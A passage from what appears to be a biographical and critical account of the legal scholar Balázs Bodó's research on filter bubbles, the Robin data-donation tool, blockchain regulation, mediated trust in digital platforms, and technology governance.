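The paper had some influence on policy. According to CPC's *Judith Möller writes report for Dutch Media Authority about filter bubbles*, the Dutch media regulator commissioned a report on filter bubbles from Möller, one of the paper's co-authors, who worked on it with Helberger. Later research has mostly supported the paper's sceptical conclusion. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, describes the idea as persisting in public debate despite scant evidence. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded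 sources in Facebook users' feeds by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation. The experiment lasted three months, so it did not test long-term effects.

### Robin, a tool for data donation

Evidence was lacking partly because only the platforms could see what they showed each user. Bodó responded with Robin, a data donation system in which volunteers let researchers record what they see and do online. He made the initial design and coordinated the development, while the company Cottage Labs wrote the software. He was also the lead author of the paper about Robin, *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2018).

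The paper explains why other methods were not enough. Companies rarely publish their code, and even the full code does not reveal what a system has learned from its data. Researchers can create fake users and compare what a site shows them, but they can't tell whether real people would get the same results. Nor does a study of one site reveal what a person sees across all the others. Robin therefore followed the user:

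1. CentERdata, which runs the LISS panel, asked panel members for their consent. The plan was to recruit 1,600 people and collect data for 24 months.
2. Each participant installed a plug-in in their web browser.
3. When the participant visited a site on an approved list, the plug-in sent the traffic through the researchers' server. Traffic to all other sites went straight to its destination.
4. The server decrypted the traffic, copied it, encrypted it again and passed it on.
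5. Filters removed passwords, financial details, private messages and information about people who had not consented.
6. The remaining data went into encrypted storage at SURF, the computing organisation of Dutch universities.

The researchers could then see what information a site collected about a participant, which news, advertisements and prices it showed, and what the participant did next. They planned to combine this data with surveys, because browsing records alone don't show whether someone learned anything from the news.

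#### Watching people to study how companies watch them

Bodó and colleagues acknowledge that to study how companies monitor people, they had to monitor people themselves, in some ways more thoroughly than any single company could. Browsing records can reveal political opinions and health problems, which EU law treats as especially sensitive, so the team needed each participant's explicit consent.

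The more clearly the team explained what Robin did, the more likely privacy-minded people were to refuse consent. About half agreed in a preliminary test and slightly fewer in the real recruitment, so the volunteers could be unrepresentative even if the panel was representative. People who know they are being watched may also browse differently.

Data protection law also requires researchers to collect only the data they need, for a purpose they define in advance, and to delete the data when they no longer need it. This conflicted with good research practice, because scientists want to keep data for new questions and let others check their results. The team chose a broad purpose, "research into the effects of personalized communication", and promised to delete the raw data five years after the last publication. It suggested that an ethics committee could give peer reviewers limited access.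 A joint committee of the university, CentERdata and an outside member could veto anything that affected the panel, including the consent form and the categories of approved sites.

These safeguards were thoughtful, but they slowed the project and limited its data. Researchers had to justify every site on the list, and adding new ones could require asking for consent again. A filter could fail without warning whenever a site changed its design. The most serious gap was that Robin worked on personal computers but not on phones or tablets, where people were spending more and more of their time.

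Bodó and his co-authors ultimately wanted permanent national panels that would track online media much as Nielsen tracks television audiences. They did not expect the law to require platforms to give researchers access to data in the foreseeable future, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. Data donation remains useful for checking what the platforms provide.

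### Readers and publishers

In 2018, Bodó, Helberger and Sarah Eskens, a legal researcher at IViR, presented a paper in Prague that divides readers into "diversity fans and diversity avoiders", according to the title on Bodó's University of Amsterdam page, whereas the filter bubble debate tends to treat them as alike. The published version, *Interested in Diversity* (2019), which Möller co-wrote, uses a survey of Dutch news readers. Many of them cared whether personalised news would be varied and whether people would still share a common body of news. Younger and less educated readers cared less about variety and also saw little news that was not personalised.

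This qualifies the reassuring conclusion of 2016. Even if hardly anyone lives in a bubble, a particular group may still be at risk, and a newspaper can't help that group by recommending more varied articles if the people in it don't read the newspaper. But the survey measured attitudes, and people who say they want varied news don't necessarily click on it.

Bodó studied the publishers' side on his own, through interviews at European quality news organisations. IViR listed the resulting article, *Selling News to Audiences*, in June 2019. According to Bodó, social media platforms personalise to hold people's attention, which they sell to advertisers. The publishers he interviewed depended more on subscriptions, so they wanted to use personalisation to win readers' loyalty and sell them news. On this account, newspapers have a commercial reason to recommend varied, high-quality articles, at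 least to readers who value them.

The argument is plausible, but interviews with managers can't show whether their software does what they intend. Quality newspapers are also the outlets most likely to have such intentions, so the findings may not apply to publishers that depend mainly on advertising.

### Political microtargeting

In 2015 Bodó won a grant to study political microtargeting, the use of data about voters to send different messages to different groups. The grant came from SIDN Fonds, a Dutch internet foundation that also helped to pay for Robin. Two years later he, Helberger and the communication scientist Claes de Vreese introduced a special issue of *Internet Policy Review* on the subject. They argued that most of the evidence came from the United States and called for research in countries with other party systems and stricter privacy laws.

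## The European grant on blockchain, research on trust and the professorship

In September 2017 Bodó won a personal Starting Grant from the ERC to study the social effects and regulation of blockchain. IViR (2017) put the sum at about €1.5 million over five years. The grant was the institute's second from the ERC, after Helberger's. Bodó began the project in 2018 and founded the Blockchain & Society Policy Research Lab to carry it out.

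### What the project set out to study

A blockchain is a record shared among many computers, designed to work without a trusted central record keeper. The best-known example is Bitcoin, which records payments. Each participating computer can hold a copy, and the software's rules determine which new entries are valid, so no bank has to confirm anyone's balance. By 2017 people were trying the same method for property registers, voting and internet domain names, but there was little research on how this would affect society or how the law should respond.

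The project description, which CORDIS publishes, asks three questions:

- What makes a blockchain application succeed from the inside? Bodó planned to map the most important projects and how they govern themselves.
- How does society adopt blockchain? He planned to document its spread and build scenarios of its effects.
- How should the law regulate it? He planned to collect the policies that governments were trying and compare how well they worked.

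The description also contains the claim that Bitcoin showed an anonymous global financial network can operate independently of banks, regulators and the state. That was an overstatement even then. Bitcoin's payment record is public, so investigators can often trace payments to people, and many users buy and sell through exchanges that states can regulate. The title of a talk Bodó gave in Glasgow in 2024, "Decentralisation will not save anyone", suggests that he later became more sceptical.

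Most of the lab's members were legal researchers. Alexandra Giannopoulou worked mainly on data protection and digital identity, Valeria Ferrari on crypto-assets and digital payments, and Heleen Janssen on services that manage people's personal data for them. Quintais, from the file-sharing project, was also a member. CORDIS's *The Disrupted Society* lists about forty publications from the project, and Bodó's colleagues wrote many of them without him.

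One problem the lab studied was the conflict between blockchain and data protection. EU law gives people a right to have personal data corrected and, in many cases, erased, but a blockchain is designed so that nobody can change an old entry without being noticed. The law also relies on an organisation being responsible for the data, and an open blockchain may not have one. In January 2019 Bodó and Giannopoulou organised a session in Brussels on whether this was "the beginning of a beautiful privacy whac-a-mole".

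### Copyright licences on a blockchain

Bodó came to blockchain partly through copyright. In June 2017, three months before IViR announced the grant, he and Quintais held a symposium in Amsterdam for people who manage and license rights. In 2018 they and the copyright scholar Daniel Gervais published the article "Blockchain and smart contracts: the missing link in copyright licensing?"

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. A songwriter could register a song, set a price for each use and let the program pass on the money. The Creative Commons licences that Bodó had promoted in Hungary also give permission in advance, but they don't collect payment. Smart contracts might do both without a collecting society or record label as an intermediary.

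Copyright is difficult to manage on a blockchain. A blockchain protects an entry against later changes but doesn't check whether it was true, so if someone registers another person's song as their own, the false record lasts. The register also can't be complete, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars its members from making foreign authors register their works to get protection. The law also lets people quote or parody a work without permission, but a program that releases a work only after payment can't judge whether a particular use counts as parody.

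Bodó returned to the subject when the market for NFTs took off. An NFT is a blockchain entry that people buy as a kind of certificate for a digital picture or other item, and buying one does not in itself transfer the copyright. He wrote about NFTs with Giannopoulou, Quintais and Péter Mezei in 2022, and with the economist Joost Poort in a 2024 chapter called "The emperor's new collectibles".

The grant also led to advisory work. Bodó sat on the jury of the European Commission's Blockchains for Social Good prize in 2019 and on the advisory board of its #DLT4Good project in 2020, according to the University of Amsterdam. From 2018 to 2020 he belonged to the Dutch group working on international blockchain standards.

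### From blockchain to trust

Blockchain's promoters often called it "trustless", meaning that a user did not have to trust a bank, or even the other party, because the software would enforce the rules. To judge that promise, Bodó needed an account of what trust is and how people produce it without blockchains. In January 2019 he gave a talk in Paris on the notions of "trust" and "trustless". He spent that August and September as a senior visiting fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies the digital society. His talk there, subtitled "What could possibly go wrong?", was about mediating trust "on a planetary scale".

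The resulting article, *Mediated trust* (Bodó, 2021), appeared online in July 2020. It treats blockchain as one of several technologies that produce trust, alongside ratings, search engines and machine learning. The article is theoretical, whereas most of Bodó's earlier research relied on server records, interviews or surveys.

#### How people come to trust each other

Bodó defines trust as the willingness to cooperate with someone despite uncertainty and the risk of harm. Interpersonal trust, which forms between people who know each other, grows out of habits, shared memories and reputation, and works best in small groups that meet face to face.

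Modern societies also need strangers to cooperate, and they rely on institutions for this. Courts, banks, newspapers and professional bodies set rules, watch whether people follow them and sometimes compensate those who lose out. Bodó takes from the sociologists Susan Shapiro and Piotr Sztompka the idea that people can trust such institutions because society has organised its distrust of them. A bank's customers don't need to believe that its managers are honest if auditors, supervisors and courts can catch dishonest ones and insurance covers the customers' losses.

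Most of these checks operate within one country, but financial crises, pandemics and technology companies cross borders. Bodó thinks this mismatch helps explain why people have lost confidence in national institutions.

#### What trust mediators change

A trust mediator is a technical service that people rely on when deciding whether to trust others. Bodó deliberately uses a broad definition of technology that includes the company behind the software, its business model and the people who work for it. Some services exist to produce trust, while others change it as a side effect:

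| | As a side effect | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | Messaging apps and social media filter how people present themselves and what they remember of each other | Uber, Airbnb, eBay and dating apps collect ratings and profiles so that strangers will deal with each other |
| In institutions | Police forces, insurers and welfare agencies let software make or guide decisions | Credit scores, blockchains and machine learning offer new grounds for confidence |

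The side effects matter because an institution's reliability depends on how it makes decisions. Software that applies fixed rules removes the official who could make a sensible exception. In Bodó's view, a machine learning system may be worse, because its answers are only probable and nobody can easily inspect the reasons for them.

In *The commodification of trust*, a short piece from 2021, Bodó sorts the services built to produce trust by whether they deal with the past, present or future. Ratings draw on a person's past behaviour, blockchains restrict what people can do in the present, and AI systems predict the future. He thinks AI systems create only an effective illusion that the uncertainty is gone.

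He adds that such services have turned trust into something that companies sell. Lawyers, insurers and even the Mafia sold trust long before the internet. He worries that commercial trust may displace the kinds that families, communities and public institutions provide. A driver whose account disappears loses a reputation built up over years, and with it the means to earn a living on the platform.

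#### Why Bodó thinks nobody can tell whether they deserve trust

*Mediated trust* then uses a standard framework from management research to assess whether the mediators are trustworthy. In this framework, someone who deserves trust must be able to do the job (ability), care about the other person's interests (benevolence) and share some basic principles with them (integrity).

Users judge a service's ability from their own experience or from what others tell them. This is a poor guide when the software changes constantly and produces different results for each user. The companies can combine everyone's experiences, but no outside body does so on a similar scale. Bodó cites his paper on Robin, a data donation tool meant to help fill this gap. He also sees an economic reason for weak safeguards. Software can serve another million users at little extra cost, but reviewing mistakes for that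 many people requires more staff, so companies employ as few reviewers as possible.

The problem with benevolence is unequal power. A platform knows intimate details about its users, who know very little about it. Shareholders, advertisers and governments can put pressure on the platform, while individual users often pay nothing, have no say in how it is run and can't easily leave. They can only have faith in it, which Bodó compares to believers' relationship with an all-powerful god.

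As for integrity, a global company has users whose values conflict, and it may have to give up business in one country to keep its principles in another. Companies that set out to disrupt existing institutions are also unlikely to share the values of people who depend on those institutions.

Bodó concludes that at best nobody can establish whether trust mediators are trustworthy, and at worst there is no reason to trust them. His argument about benevolence is the most convincing, because it depends on incentives that anyone can observe. His argument about ability is too broad. It fits search engines, whose users never see the better answers left out, but it fits eBay less well, because buyers there find out whether the parcel arrived. Bodó says he derived the theory from a close reading of real services and the disputes around them, but he left the cases out because they would soon be out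 of date. Readers therefore can't check which services fit his conclusion.

### Regulation as the remedy

In an interview about his professorship in 2025, Bodó said that people who rely on digital technologies as if they were trustworthy are foolish, because the little we know about them should not inspire much confidence. He also said that regulation and public oversight "can help a lot" to make these technologies more trustworthy.

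This sounds more hopeful than *Mediated trust*, but that article ends with much the same remedy. In it, Bodó asks for clear rules, fair procedures for disputes, ways to correct mistakes and accountability to outsiders, including regulators and local communities. He considers technical safeguards such as open-source code necessary but probably not enough. His claim that nobody can establish the mediators' trustworthiness is therefore best read as applying to the institutions of 2020. Few customers can judge a bank's inner workings either, but as he pointed out in the interview, banks and lawyers work under sophisticated rules, while similar rules for platforms were only beginning to emerge.

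The remedy addresses some of his objections better than others. A regulator can force a company to open its records, hear complaints and pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to take its users' interests seriously. Vouching for software that changes every week and treats each user differently is much harder. A national law can also set the values a company must follow in that country, but the conflict with users elsewhere remains.

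Bodó acknowledged that people also have to trust the regulator, and that many Greeks might not, having lost faith in EU institutions during the financial crisis. His answer is that nobody should have to trust any institution blindly, because each one checks the others. But his own example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, shows how badly these checks can fail. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Bodó called the algorithm badly designed but mainly blamed the institutions that should have stopped it. The Netherlands has independent courts, a free press and fairly high public trust, yet the checks still took years to work.

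In 2021 he had gone further and written that society should stop using technological trust systems if it can't make them trustworthy. He did not repeat this in the interview.

### What Facebook users rely on

*Mediated trust* says little about what users think. Bodó studied their views in a survey with Márton Bene and Zsolt Boda, two Hungarian political scientists. The polling company Ipsos carried out 1,000 online interviews in each of seven countries (the Netherlands, Germany, France, Portugal, Hungary, Greece and Estonia) between 25 February and 10 March 2022. The ERC grant paid for the survey, and Bodó, Bene and colleagues (2024) released the data in *European survey on trust in and on Meta platforms*.

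All respondents had had a Facebook account in the previous twelve months. The sample matches each country's adult population by age, education and income, but it may not represent Facebook users, who could differ from other adults. The interviews began the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people had unusual reasons to wonder what to believe online.

The researchers tested three beliefs that might support trust in Facebook, and in the people and information users encounter there. These were that users can protect themselves, that the company will protect them, and that governments will regulate the company effectively. The first results appeared in a working paper, *Standing naked in the storm* (2023). Trust depended mostly on people's general attitudes, such as how trusting they were overall, and less on anything specific to Facebook. Among the Facebook-specific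 factors, users' confidence in the company and in themselves mattered most. Users did not seem to expect regulation to make the platform or its information trustworthy.

Bodó and his co-authors consider both main supports shaky. They see ample evidence that Meta, Facebook's owner, has not acted in its users' best interests. And although users felt able to protect themselves, they seemed not to use even the few tools Facebook gave them to do so. The second finding is more telling because it comes from the survey itself, from a comparison of what people believed about themselves with what they reported doing.

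The journal version, *False sense of security and a flurry of misplaced trust* (2026), which went online in April 2025, adds that the two supports for trust, confidence in the company and confidence in one's own ability to stay safe, strengthen each other. Each increases trust less among people who lack the other, so users apparently don't make up for a lack of one with the other. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the confidence or the trust came first. People may think well of Facebook's owner and feel safe because they already trust Facebook.

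The working paper calls the low expectations of regulation "somewhat disturbing" because, it argues, only governments can provide effective safeguards. A simpler explanation is that the interviews took place seven months before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, its main law on platforms' responsibilities, in October 2022. Respondents could hardly have relied on protections that did not exist yet, so a new survey would be a fairer test. The claim that only governments can help also goes further than *Mediated trust*, where Bodó wanted technical safeguards and better rules within companies as well.

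### Who bears the risk

Bodó later wrote a theoretical article, *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society* (2026), with Linda Weigl and the communication scientist Theo Araujo, who had also worked on the survey data. Its subject is the risk of loss that trust always involves, and who bears it. They review research on six areas of life in which digital technology has changed how people trust each other or institutions, and argue that trust mediators create new risks and move old ones from one group to another.

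*Mediated trust* had already given the example of sharing platforms and online shops, which protect users against obvious fraud but otherwise leave them to check strangers themselves, using the ratings and profiles provided. The platform earns money from the transaction it has made possible, but much of the risk stays with the user, who may have little recourse after misjudging a stranger.

This lets Bodó ask who pays when something goes wrong, which is more useful than asking whether a whole class of technology deserves trust. Researchers can compare two services on this point, and regulators can change who pays, for instance by making a platform liable or requiring it to insure its users. The article is a review, however, and does not measure how much risk has moved or in which direction overall. Bodó has continued with the subject, giving talks in Tilburg and Bordeaux in 2026 on how the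 EU regulates risk.

### The chair in Amsterdam

Bodó became a full professor in 2025. IViR gives 1 January as the starting date of his chair, while *prof. dr. B. Bodó, 1975*, his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors, gives 1 March.

The chair's special emphasis is technology governance, which means steering technologies and their effects through law and other means, such as markets, institutions and technical design. IViR expects Bodó to look for principles that apply across technologies, because lawyers, economists and social scientists tend to study AI, platforms and infrastructure separately. His ERC project was good preparation for this, because it began with a single technology, blockchain, and moved on to trust. The chair also covers how people and companies avoid or resist new rules, which he had studied among file sharers.

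Since 2024 Bodó has also directed the law school's new advanced master's programme in technology governance. He leads Trust in the Digital Society, a research priority area that began in 2023 and brings together researchers from across the university. In August 2025 he organised a two-day conference, the Amsterdam Trust Summit, with Weigl, Araujo and others.

Bodó gave his inaugural lecture on 23 April 2026. The university announced it as "The governance of technology, the government of others", but the published text is called *The governance of technology, the government of the self and of others* (2026). The longer title echoes that of a lecture course by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Mediated trust*, Bodó had cited Foucault's work on how states govern populations.

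The summary in the University of Amsterdam's *The governance of technology, the government of others* presents law as an instrument of power that has traditionally restrained and directed technology. Law now has competition, because a few technology companies have gained power of their own and digital systems guide what individuals choose and how populations behave. On this view, governing technology means governing people's lives, and rules that address only product defects will miss most of the harm.

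This complicates the remedy that Bodó proposed a year earlier. Public oversight can make a platform more trustworthy only if the state is strong enough to impose it, and in the lecture Bodó assumes that legal power is no longer secure. He asks what knowledge and instruments would be needed to govern such systems, and how lawyers can prepare for a future in which their own profession's power is disrupted next.
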